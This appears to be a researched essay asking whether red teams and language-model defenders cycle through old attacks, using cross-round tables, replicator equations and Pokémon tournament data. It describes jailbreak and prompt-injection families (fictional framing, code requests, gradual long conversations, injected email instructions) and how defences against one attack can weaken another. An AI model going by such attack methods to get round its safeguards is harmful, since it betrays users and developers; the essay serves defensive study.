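# Do Red Teams and Model Defenders Go Round in Circles? Repeated Attack and Defence Rounds as a Metagame

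## Attack and defence rounds, and how to recognise a cycle

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use red teams of people and other programs to look for inputs that make a model misbehave. The developer trains the model to withstand what the red team found, tests it again, releases it, and waits for the next attack. Each such exchange is a round, and a model in public use goes through many. The rounds may lead to safer models, or they may go in circles, with old weaknesses returning as developers fix new ones.

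OpenAI described one round in a December 2025 post about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. Its automated red team had found a new class of attacks on the agent, and the company responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. ITPro reported that OpenAI repeats this process continuously and gives priority to attacks that currently succeed. That priority is sensible, but it leaves open what happens to protection against attacks that stopped succeeding a year ago. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection, the kind of attack in question, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the general method, adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that break the model, train on them, and repeat.

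### The basic terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone might present a request for forbidden instructions as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material a model reads, meant to turn it against its user or operator. If a user asks an assistant to summarise their email, one message might contain a line telling it to send the user's files to a stranger. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a jailbreaker is the user, working against the developer, while a prompt injector is an outsider working against the user. Prompt injection is possible because a language model has no separate channel for instructions, which *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) identifies as the root of the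 problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the two overlap, since an injected instruction can itself aim at a jailbreak.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack works. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 30%. The rate per scenario can be far higher when each scenario allows many attempts. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, it works at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. One method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request and got 89%, while the other was scored on a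 single response to each request and got 31%, so the two scores cannot show which method is better.

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks, written before the defence under test existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, ran both kinds against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter. The filter reduced the success rate of precomputed attacks from about 26% of harmful requests to 8%. Against X-Teaming, an attack that revises its prompts after seeing the model's replies, the filter reduced the success rate only from 50% to 40%. Nasr and colleagues found a much wider gap between static and adaptive attacks for two defences against prompt injection, where static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios and an adaptive search in more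 than 95%. Most safety evaluations still run a fixed set of jailbreaks against a fixed model once, according to *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026).

The term "metagame" comes from trading-card games, where players use it for the choice of a deck based on what they expect others to bring, and also for the current mix of decks. If half the players bring fast, aggressive decks, a slow deck built to survive the first turns does well. Once enough players switch to slow decks, a deck that beats those does well instead. Attackers of language models face a similar choice when they pick a family of attacks, as do developers when they decide what to train against.

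### Four courses that repeated rounds can take

- A cycle: old strategies return to use because they work again. Attackers drop fictional framing once models resist it, then take it up again when a later model falls for it.
- Settlement: the mix of strategies stops changing. Several attacks may stay in use, and the attack success rate may stay well above zero.
- Steady improvement by one side: each new defender, for instance, withstands more than the last, and attackers cannot keep up.
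- An arms race: new strategies keep arriving on both sides, and the old ones stay dead.

Biologists know these patterns from hosts and parasites. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, surveyed 219 theoretical papers and described stable equilibria with one type or several, arms races, parasites that chase their hosts without ever returning to an earlier form, and cycles. They also warn that a cycle can look like progress in one direction over a short period, which applies to anyone watching language models for a year or two. An arms race can also turn into a cycle later, as it did in one experiment with bacteria and the viruses that infect them.

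Cycles are common in computer experiments where two populations evolve against each other. Simione and Nolfi (2019) wrote that similar strategies are usually "abandoned and rediscovered over and over again". Language models and their attackers may or may not behave like those populations, and finding out takes the right measurements.

### Why a rising and falling success rate is not enough

If the attack success rate on a company's models falls for two releases and then climbs back, an old attack may be working again, which would point to a cycle, or a new attack may have appeared, which would point to an arms race. The testers may also have allowed more tries or changed the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. The curve looks the same in all these cases because it compares each round's attackers only with that round's defenders, and both change between rounds.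 Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such curves "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress or cycling.

*CoDeL* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together on prompt injection, and its results depend heavily on which side is learning. When both learned, the attack success rate fell from 29% to 3% over ten rounds. When only the defender learned, against a static attack set, it fell from 40% to 4.5% within three rounds. When only the attacker learned, it rose from 27% to 66%.

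The attacker's success rate can also rise while its attacks become less convincing. In *CHASE* (2026), another study of joint training, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% to 76% over three rounds, while its successful attacks' average score for being convincing fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. A flat success rate doesn't mean that neither side is adapting. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* points out that infection rates between bacteria and phages from the same time may hardly change while both adapt, because each side's adaptation cancels the other's.

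### The cross-round table and three tests

The remedy is to hold one side fixed while varying the other. A cross-round table records how attackers from every round perform against defenders from every round, including pairs that never met in practice. Biologists make these comparisons by thawing frozen microbes, and a developer can make them by keeping old models and attacks.

In this invented example of a cycle, attackers have three families of attack: fictional framing, requests in code, and long conversations that gradually approach the forbidden topic. Each defender blocks the family that worked in the previous round, keeps some protection against the one that worked the round before, and has lost its protection against the third. The numbers are the percentage of test scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

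| Attackers from | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (fiction) | 70 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Round 2 (code) | 40 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Round 3 (long conversation) | 10 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Round 4 (fiction) | 70 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Round 5 (code) | 40 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

Every value on the diagonal, where attackers meet the defender of their own round, is 70. Publishing only those five figures would make it look as if nothing was changing.

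In the next table, also invented, the defenders improve steadily. The attackers improve too, but more slowly.

| Attackers from | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 70 | 55 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Round 3 | 80 | 65 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Round 4 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Round 5 | 90 | 80 | 65 | 45 | 30 |

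Three tests tell the tables apart.

If a retired attack regains its force, the numbers along its row fall and then rise again. In the cycle, the round 1 attack drops from 70 to 10 and is back at 70 against Defender 4. In the second table, every row falls and none recovers. A recovery shows only that protection has lapsed; for a full cycle, attackers must also go back to using the attack.

*Do later attackers do worse than earlier ones against older defenders?* Reading down a column shows this. In the cycle, the round 3 attackers succeed against Defender 1 in 10% of scenarios, compared with 70% for the round 1 attackers. In the second table, later attackers beat old defenders more easily than earlier attackers did. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them show both patterns. Viruses on horse chestnut leaves infected bacteria from the recent past well and bacteria from four months earlier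 less well, whereas laboratory cultures more often show an arms race, according to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*. This test can mislead on its own, because attackers who forget old skills might never return to them.

*Does the payoff table contain rings?* A payoff table lists how each attack fares against each defence, and a ring is a set of strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Because attackers play only against defenders, the smallest ring has two attacks and two defences. An attack beats a defender if its success rate is above 50%. In the cycle table, the round 1 attack beats Defender 1, Defender 1 stops the round 2 attack, the round 2 attack beats Defender 2, and Defender 2 stops the round 1 attack. The second table has no such ring, because every later attacker beats all the defenders that an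 earlier one beats. A ring makes a cycle possible but not certain, because play can still settle on a mix of strategies, depending on how the players adjust. The replicator equations describe that adjustment.

As in the second table, the values in each row of an arms race fall and stay low, but here the diagonal stays high because each round brings a new attack that works. Once attack and defence settle, each new row and column repeats the one before it.

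Real tables are messier than invented ones. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published plots of this kind from computer experiments. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular tartan of blocks and lines, but none showed the regular diagonal bands of an ideal cycle. Their own simulations of rock-paper-scissors produced tartan from both irregular cycles and random drift, so telling the two apart requires a closer look at which strategies the players used. The cross-round table also covers only attacks that have already been invented, so a defender that withstands all of them may still fall to the next one.

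### Two conditions for a cycle

Defending against one attack must cost protection against another. Without that cost the developer piles up protections, and no old attack ever works again.

Training a model against one attack does sometimes make it more vulnerable to another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Its average frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They attribute this to the model having learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse. Other pairs of defences helped each other. For example, training against jailbreaks also made the model less inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The study tested one model, and frustration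 is an unusual kind of attack, so the result shows that one defence can weaken another but is little evidence of how often this happens.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) gives a reason to think that developers can often avoid a cycle. Training a model that ranks search results against inserted sentences cut the success rate of that attack from 21% to 0.2%, but it made word-swapping attacks easier, lowering the average number of edits they needed from 62 to about 52. Training against several kinds of attack at once kept the success rate of inserted sentences down to 0.3% and raised the number of edits needed for word-swapping to 151. Ranking search results is very different from refusing dangerous requests, though, and a chatbot also has to stay helpful. Le and colleagues observe that a model that refuses everything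 has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. A developer may therefore loosen an old protection just to make a model more helpful.

A cycle also requires attackers to abandon attacks that stop working. If old attacks stay in use, a defender that drops its protection against them is immediately vulnerable, so it has good reason to keep that protection. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. A language model wrote new programs over many rounds. When each new program had to fight as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one, the number of three-way rings fell by 77%. Because the programs attack and defend at the same time, the experiment does not separate the effect of the attacker's memory from that of the defender's. The condition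 seems doubtful for public jailbreaks, since old attack texts stay online and are easy to try again. It is more plausible for an automated attacker whose developer trains it only against the newest model.

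## When adaptation cycles and when it settles: replicator dynamics

The replicator equation describes how the mix of strategies in a population changes when players take up whatever is working. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978. In biology it stands for natural selection, because animals with a good strategy leave more offspring. It also covers people who imitate successful behaviour, as Garrido-da-Silva and Castro (2016), in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game*, point out. That makes it a reasonable first model of attackers who pick up the jailbreaks that others report as working. The equation is

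*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)

where *x*ᵢ is the share of players using strategy *i*, *x*ᵢ′ is the rate at which that share changes, *f*ᵢ is the strategy's payoff and *F* is the average payoff of the whole population. Suppose 20% of attackers use fictional framing, and it succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the average attack. Its share then grows at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two percentage points per unit of time. A rare strategy grows slowly at first however good it is, and a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero.

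A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. The strategies can be mixed, which means a player chooses among several moves with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any other mix. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts exactly at a Nash equilibrium stays there, but one that starts elsewhere may or may not reach it.

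### Rock-paper-scissors

Let a win pay *a*, a loss cost *b* and a tie pay nothing. A simple way to follow the population is to multiply the three shares together. The product is largest, at 1/27, when all three are equal, and it falls towards zero as any one of them dies out. Under the replicator equation, the product grows at the rate

(*a* − *b*)(1 − 3*Q*)

where *Q* is rock's share times paper's, plus paper's times scissors', plus scissors' times rock's. *Q* reaches its maximum of 1/3 when the shares are equal, so the second bracket is positive everywhere else, and the direction of travel depends only on whether wins outweigh losses.

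If a win adds as much to a player's payoff as a loss subtracts, the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The product of the three shares then stays constant, and the population goes round a closed loop for ever. If it starts at 60% rock, paper grows first, then scissors, then rock again. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the product rises and the population spirals in towards equal shares. If a loss subtracts more, the population spirals outwards and spends longer and longer stretches playing almost nothing but rock, then paper, then scissors. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro credit this analysis to Zeeman, who published it in 1980.

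So the same ring of strategies can produce a cycle that repeats indefinitely, dies away or grows, depending on the size of the payoffs.

### Two attack families and one defender

Attackers and defenders choose from different lists of strategies, so each side needs its own replicator equation. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) applies this two-population model to metagames, where each move is a whole style of play.

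Suppose there are two families of attack, A and B. Each succeeds in 60% of attempts if the defender ignores it and in 10% if the defender puts all its effort into stopping it, and the success rate falls linearly with effort in between. A share *p* of attackers use A, and the defender puts a share *q* of its effort into stopping A.

Attack A then succeeds at a rate of 0.6 − 0.5*q*, and attack B at 0.1 + 0.5*q*. With only two strategies, the replicator equation reduces to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between their payoffs, which here is 0.5 − *q*. The defender wants the success rate to be low. Putting everything on A would leave an average rate of 0.6 − 0.5*p*, and putting everything on B would leave 0.1 + 0.5*p*, so effort on A is worth *p* − 0.5 more than effort on B. The two equations are

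*p*′ = *p*(1 − *p*)(0.5 − *q*)

*q*′ = *q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − 0.5)

Attackers move towards A while the defender neglects it, and the defender moves towards A while most attackers are using it. Neither side moves at the Nash equilibrium, *p* = *q* = 0.5, where every attack succeeds 35% of the time and neither side can do better by changing.

From any other mixed start, play goes round in a loop. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) grows at the relative rate 2(0.5 − *p*)(0.5 − *q*), and *q*(1 − *q*) shrinks at the same relative rate. Their product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) therefore stays constant, which keeps play on a closed curve. Near the centre, if *u* and *v* are the distances of *p* and *q* from 0.5, the equations become *u*′ = −*v*/4 and *v*′ = *u*/4. These describe motion round a circle at a quarter of a radian per unit of time, so one loop takes 8π, or about 25, time units. How long a unit lasts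 in practice depends on how fast attackers copy one another and how fast the developer shifts its effort.

Wider loops take longer. The one through *p* = *q* = 0.9 takes about 39 time units:

| Time | Attackers using A | Effort on A | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 51% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% | 51% |
| 39 | 90% | 90% | 19% |

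In a test at time 0, 19% of attacks succeed, because most attackers use A and the defender has prepared for A. At time 10 the defender is still exactly as well prepared for A, but the attackers have switched to B, and 51% of attacks succeed in the same test. Neither figure is typical of the whole loop. The average success rate at any moment is 0.35 − (*p* − 0.5)(*q* − 0.5), and the last term averages to zero over a complete loop, so the long-run average is 35% whether the loop is wide or narrow.

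In this model, patching faster doesn't help the defender either, as long as each patch comes at the expense of another. If the defender shifts its effort four times as fast, a loop near the centre takes half as long, but the average is still 35%.

### What stops the cycle

The most direct way to end the cycle is for patches to accumulate. Both success rates then fall to 10% and stay there. Attackers may still switch between families, but they gain nothing from it.

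A general defence can also end the cycle, but only if it is good enough to replace the targeted ones. Suppose a general measure held both families to a 20% success rate. That beats the 35% the defender gets from dividing its effort between A and B, so it would move all its effort to the general measure and play would settle at 20%. A measure that held both at 40% would fall out of use, and the cycle would go on. The general measure must also work equally well against both families. If it held A at 20% and B at 15%, attackers would shift towards A, extra effort on A would help again, and a new cycle would start around an average of about 19%. If the developer instead keeps the targeted defences and adds a filter that halves the success of every attack, the average falls to 17.5% and each loop takes twice as long, but the cycle continues.

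Some games have a saddle point in pure strategies, a pair of single moves where neither side gains by switching alone. Suppose B is a weak attack that succeeds 8% of the time with no defence and 2% with full defence. Attack A succeeds at least 10% of the time whatever the defender does, so all attackers end up using A, the defender puts all its effort into defending against A, and the success rate settles at 10%.

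Random experimentation has a similar effect. If 2% of attackers and 2% of the defender's effort move to a random choice in each unit of time, play spirals inwards, and near the centre each loop is about 40% smaller than the one before. But experimentation doesn't always stop the cycling. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro cite versions of rock-paper-scissors with mutation in which the population ends up in a cycle of fixed size.

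### More strategies, and play in rounds

Real attackers have more than two families to choose from, and with more strategies the loops no longer have to close. But Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that play is still recurrent in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy. This means that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The result holds for a broad class of learning rules, including the replicator equation, in which players favour whatever has earned most so far but keep some spread across their options.

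The proof has two parts. First, the rules preserve volume. If we describe each starting point by the payoffs its strategies have built up, a cloud of nearby points may stretch and fold, but its volume never shrinks, so it can't collapse onto an equilibrium. Second, a conserved quantity like *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) keeps play within a bounded region. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares this quantity to energy and interprets it as the total distance from the Nash equilibrium. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that when a system preserves volume and stays within a bounded region, almost every starting point leads to play that keeps returning close to where it began.

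Recurrence puts no limit on how long play takes to return, and play can look irregular in between. It also applies only to strategies that some equilibrium uses. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the other strategies die out, and play then keeps circling among those that remain. Boone and Piliouras (2019) found the same division for a single population whose members play one another. In that setting, play is recurrent if an equilibrium uses every strategy, and otherwise the strategies that no equilibrium uses vanish. An attack that is worse than some mix of other attacks can therefore disappear for good while the rest keep returning.

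Red teams and developers act in rounds, though, and this changes the result. The round-by-round counterpart of the replicator equation is the multiplicative weights update. After each round, it multiplies every strategy's share by *e* raised to the power (ε × payoff), where ε sets how strongly players react, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, this rule moves play away from the equilibrium and towards the edges, where some strategies have almost no share.

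Play drifts outward because each round takes a straight step in the direction the loop is heading at that moment, and a straight step from a curved loop lands slightly outside it. In the A/B example with ε = 1, the distance from the centre grows by about 3% a round near the centre, and it more than doubles over a loop of about 26 rounds. Halving ε makes a loop last about 50 rounds, but each loop is still roughly one and a half times as wide as the last. Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* independently proved the outward drift and showed that each round's push depends on how much payoffs vary between strategies. This variation is zero only at equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras also found the drift with step sizes that shrink over time and with several other learning rules. Some rules that anticipate the opponent's next move do converge,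 so a player can avoid the drift by using one of them.

Cheung also found that, in a two-player zero-sum game whose only equilibrium uses every strategy, at least two strategies keep falling to almost nothing and recovering forever if ε is small enough. If attack and defence worked like this, ignoring an attack that had nearly vanished from use would be no safer than ignoring a popular one.

### Separating ranking from rings

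Payoff tables from real contests, including card-game tournaments, usually mix overall strength with rings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to separate the two. Each player gets a rating equal to its average result against everyone. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their matchup, and the rest is the cyclic part.

Their example uses three Go programs: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%, which completes a ring. Subtracting 50 points from each win rate gives winning margins of 20, 50 and 10 points. If each program's margin against itself is counted as zero, the average margins are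 +10 for the policy version, +3.3 for the value version and −13.3 for Zen. By these ratings, the policy version should beat the value version by 6.7 points, but it lost by 20, a gap of 26.7. In the other two matchups, the winner also did 26.7 points better than the ratings predict.

A single rating can't express this. Elo, the rating system used in chess, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matchups when Balduzzi and colleagues fitted it to these programs and five others. When they added two numbers per player to capture rings, the predictions were right for all three. Their split uses the logarithm of the odds instead of simple margins, but the idea is the same.

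It also works for attacks and defences. Each attack gets an average success rate, each defence gets an average rate of being beaten, and the cyclic part is whatever these averages leave unexplained. In the A/B example every average is 35%, so the averages explain none of the differences between results. Predictions from the averages are off by up to 43 points in the invented cross-round table of a cycle, but by at most 5 in the table of steady improvement. An unexplained remainder doesn't prove that there is a ring, however, because a far stronger attack can stay ahead of a weaker one against every defence even though its lead varies.

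In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that every symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and used the split to explain when self-play fails. In self-play, a program trains against its own latest version. This works if beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones, as it does in a transitive game. In a cyclic game, each new version beats its predecessor but gets no stronger overall.

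They also point out that a payoff table can't rule out cycles that involve strategies nobody has tried. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better, because they haven't seen that scissors beats paper and loses to rock. So a table in which new defences beat all known attacks can't rule out a cycle.

### The spinning top

How cyclic a real game is may depend on how well people play it. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that games people enjoy share a structure. Cycles are few among very weak players, because some players lose to everyone. Among middling players, many styles beat one another in cycles. Towards the top, the cycles shrink again and skill decides most games.

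They tested this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. For most of them, they generated about a thousand computer players of varying strength, some of which were trying to lose, and recorded in a table how each fared against the others. They then found the Nash equilibrium of the table, removed the players it used, which formed the first group, and repeated the process on the rest. A large group means many styles are needed at that level. In all nine games, the groups were largest at the middle levels.

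The paper also proves that Go contains a ring of at least 2^1000 strategies. In this artificial construction, each player uses its opening moves as a code to identify itself, then wins or loses on purpose depending on its opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play this way, so one can infer little from the figure about rings that matter in practice.

To test the effect of memory, they kept a population of past players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with a new one that beat the population on average. Small populations went round in circles. Once the population passed a critical size, training reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. This fits the Core War result that programs facing more of their predecessors formed fewer rings. In an artificial, purely cyclic game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling.

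It is unclear whether attacks on language models have this shape. Czarnecki and colleagues studied symmetric games that people play for pleasure, and argue that players enjoy them because they become less cyclic as skill grows. Red teaming has no such reason to become less cyclic. It may be closer to Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields, much as the defender in the A/B example divides its effort. In Blotto, Czarnecki and colleagues found instead that better players had to mix more strategies.

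### Experiments with people

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) tested whether people cycle when they play for money, using 11 groups of eight students. Each student played against the group's average choice in periods of 180 seconds, while a coloured map on the screen showed which choices would currently pay best.

The payoffs came in two main versions with the same Nash equilibrium, in which players choose two of the moves 25% of the time each and the third 50%. In the stable version, a win paid 30 or 60 points more than a tie, and a loss paid only 6 or 12 points less. The unstable version swapped these amounts. Theory predicts that cycles die out in the stable version and persist in the unstable one.

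When students could change their choices continuously but only gradually, the groups cycled in both the stable and unstable versions of the game. One sample period of the stable game had about a dozen loops, most straying less than 10 percentage points from equilibrium, while a period of the unstable game had ten much wider loops. In a third version with the ring reversed, the groups cycled in the opposite direction, as theory predicts. The loops in the stable game should have shrunk to nothing, but they didn't. Large steps can sustain a cycle in theory, but the loops were clearest where the steps were smallest, so step size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

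When everyone chose at the same time every nine seconds, Cason and colleagues found weak cycles or none. They also mention an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues that reported no cycles in 30 groups playing 100 rounds each. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, challenged the finding about simultaneous play, saying the method for counting cycles contained two mathematical mistakes.

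A larger experiment supports the challenge. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six, with new random pairs every round. Students saw only their own result and their opponent's move. A loss paid 0, a tie paid 1, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. In theory, play should settle when a win pays more than 2.

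Groups cycled at every payoff. On average they completed between 0.018 and 0.031 loops per round, or one loop every 32 to 56 rounds. They cycled slightly faster in the second half than in the first. The students' overall choices were close to the Nash equilibrium, at 36% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors, so anyone who checked only the averages would have concluded that play had settled.

The students tended to repeat a move after winning and, when a win paid 2 or more, to change it in a particular direction after losing. A model of only these habits predicted between 0.017 and 0.035 loops per round, close to the observed rate. According to the review *The Rock--Paper--Scissors Game* (2019), such a model produces cycles even if players have no preferred direction when they change moves, as long as their chance of repeating a move depends on whether they won, tied or lost. A group can therefore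 cycle without anyone planning ahead or knowing what the group is doing.

These experiments show that cycles can persist in small groups of people, including where theory predicts they will fade. The participants all had the same three moves, fixed payoffs and quick feedback, but attackers of language models can't count on any of these conditions.

### What the equation leaves out

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance has no effect. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) explains that in a small population, a strategy can die out by chance. A handful of developers is a very small population. The equation also treats payoffs as fixed, but a new model can change all of them at once.

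The closed loops also depend on the game being exactly zero-sum. In Garrido-da-Silva and Castro's version of rock-paper-scissors, where two players value ties differently, the loops disappear whenever the two values don't sum to zero, and play moves toward the edges of the strategy space. Developers care about cost and helpfulness as well as attacks, so their contest with attackers isn't exactly zero-sum.

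The replicator equation's largest omission is invention. Traulsen and Hauert call the equation "non-innovative" because a strategy that has died out never comes back, and one that nobody has thought of can't appear. If someone discovers a new attack, the modeller has to add it by hand.

Suppose play in the A/B example is at equilibrium, with both families succeeding 35% of the time, when someone finds a new family C that succeeds 60% of the time because the defender has done nothing about it. If 1% of attackers start using C and the defender doesn't respond, half of all attackers will be using it after about 18 time units, which is less time than play near the centre takes to complete one loop.

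If the defender then has to divide the same effort among three families, the equilibrium success rate rises from 35% to 43%. With ten families it would be 55%, little better for the defender than no defence. If patches accumulate instead, each new family succeeds for a while, then its success rate drops to 10% and stays there, as in an arms race. Given the list of attacks, the equation can describe either case, but it can't predict how often new ones will arrive.

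## Card games: Pokémon and Hearthstone tournament data

Players of Pokémon, Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering adapt to one another, and publishers introduce new strategies whenever they release cards. Players build their decks before a game, often copying lists that win, and websites record which decks people used and how they did. Because deck size is limited, a card that helps against one opponent takes the place of a card that would help against another, and a cycle needs this kind of trade-off.

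### A ring among Pokémon decks

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) builds a payoff table from Pokémon tournaments with at least 50 players, held from 29 January to 19 February 2026. The table covers the 14 most common types of deck, which made up 69.5% of the field. Each type is named after its main cards.

A deck's expected win rate is its average win rate against all 14 deck types, weighted by how common each type is. A tie counts as a third of a win, as it does in the tournaments, so the average across the 14 types is about 48% rather than 50%. Dragapult was the most popular deck, with 15.5% of the field, but its expected win rate was slightly below average, at 46.7%. Grimmsnarl had 5.1% of the field and the highest expected win rate, 52.7%.

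The next table gives the win rate, in per cent, of the deck on the left against the deck at the top.

| | Dragapult | Charizard | Gardevoir | Grimmsnarl | Mega Absol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragapult | 49.4 | 64.1 | 34.3 | 38.6 | 38.2 |
| Charizard | 32.4 | 48.7 | 55.8 | 39.7 | 47.1 |
| Gardevoir | 62.7 | 39.4 | 48.0 | 37.4 | 40.2 |
| Grimmsnarl | 57.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 34.4 |
| Mega Absol | 57.6 | 47.5 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 49.4 |

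Dragapult beats Charizard (64.1%), Charizard beats Gardevoir (55.8%), and Gardevoir beats Dragapult (62.7%), forming a ring. When rated the same way as the three Go programs, these decks differ by at most about 5 percentage points, and each winner does about 11 points better than the ratings predict. The table also shows some ranking, since Grimmsnarl beats all three of these decks.

The game's rules help create such matchups. Every Pokémon has a type, and Psychic Pokémon are weak to Dark ones. Decks that attack with Dark Pokémon, such as Grimmsnarl and Mega Absol, had the advantage in 13 of their 15 matchups with Psychic decks, including Dragapult.

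Ramos and Soria also drew a diagram of four decks to show how the matchups interact, but it doesn't contain a ring. Raging Bolt beats Mega Absol (67.3%), Mega Absol beats Grimmsnarl (62.1%), and Grimmsnarl beats Dragapult (57.2%). Dragapult would have to beat Raging Bolt to close the ring, but Raging Bolt beats Dragapult (51.0%).

They then computed a Nash equilibrium, splitting ties evenly to make the game zero-sum. The equilibrium mix is 34.3% Grimmsnarl, 29.4% Raging Bolt, 10.2% each of Charizard and Mega Absol, 9.1% Gholdengo, 4.3% Gardevoir and 2.5% Alakazam. Dragapult is not in the mix and would win only 46% of games against it. The mix differs greatly from the real field, where only 3.3% of players used Raging Bolt. Alakazam is included even though it had the lowest expected win rate of all 14 decks in the real field, because a deck that does badly against the current field can still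 be needed against a different one.

These weights imply a four-deck ring that the diagram does not show, in which Raging Bolt beats Mega Absol, Mega Absol beats Grimmsnarl, Grimmsnarl beats Charizard, and Charizard beats Raging Bolt. The last result follows because every deck in an equilibrium mix must win exactly half its games against the mix as a whole. Charizard loses to Grimmsnarl, the largest part of the mix, and gains too little from the smaller parts to make up for it, so it must beat Raging Bolt in about 58% of games.

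The exact equilibrium mix is sensitive to small errors in the win rates. Ramos and Soria drew every win rate at random from within its margin of error, recomputed the equilibrium, and repeated this 10,000 times. Only 2.1% of the runs produced the same set of decks. Grimmsnarl, Mega Absol and Raging Bolt each appeared in more than 96% of runs, but Grimmsnarl's share ranged from 0% to 48%.

Dragapult stayed out of the mix in 78% of the runs. Ramos and Soria call its exclusion robust because it would hold even if every matchup were off by up to 2 percentage points, which they describe as several times the sampling error. But by their own figures, the margin of error on a single matchup is between 1.8 and 9 points, so the 78% is a better guide to how robust the exclusion is.

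They also used the replicator equation to forecast which decks would gain players in the next step, and compared three forecasts with trend data from one day after the study period. Mega Absol and Gardevoir were rising, as forecast. Grimmsnarl was falling, even though it had the highest expected win rate. Ramos and Soria attribute the fall to a rise in Mega Absol, which beats Grimmsnarl, and say a one-step forecast can't account for that rise.

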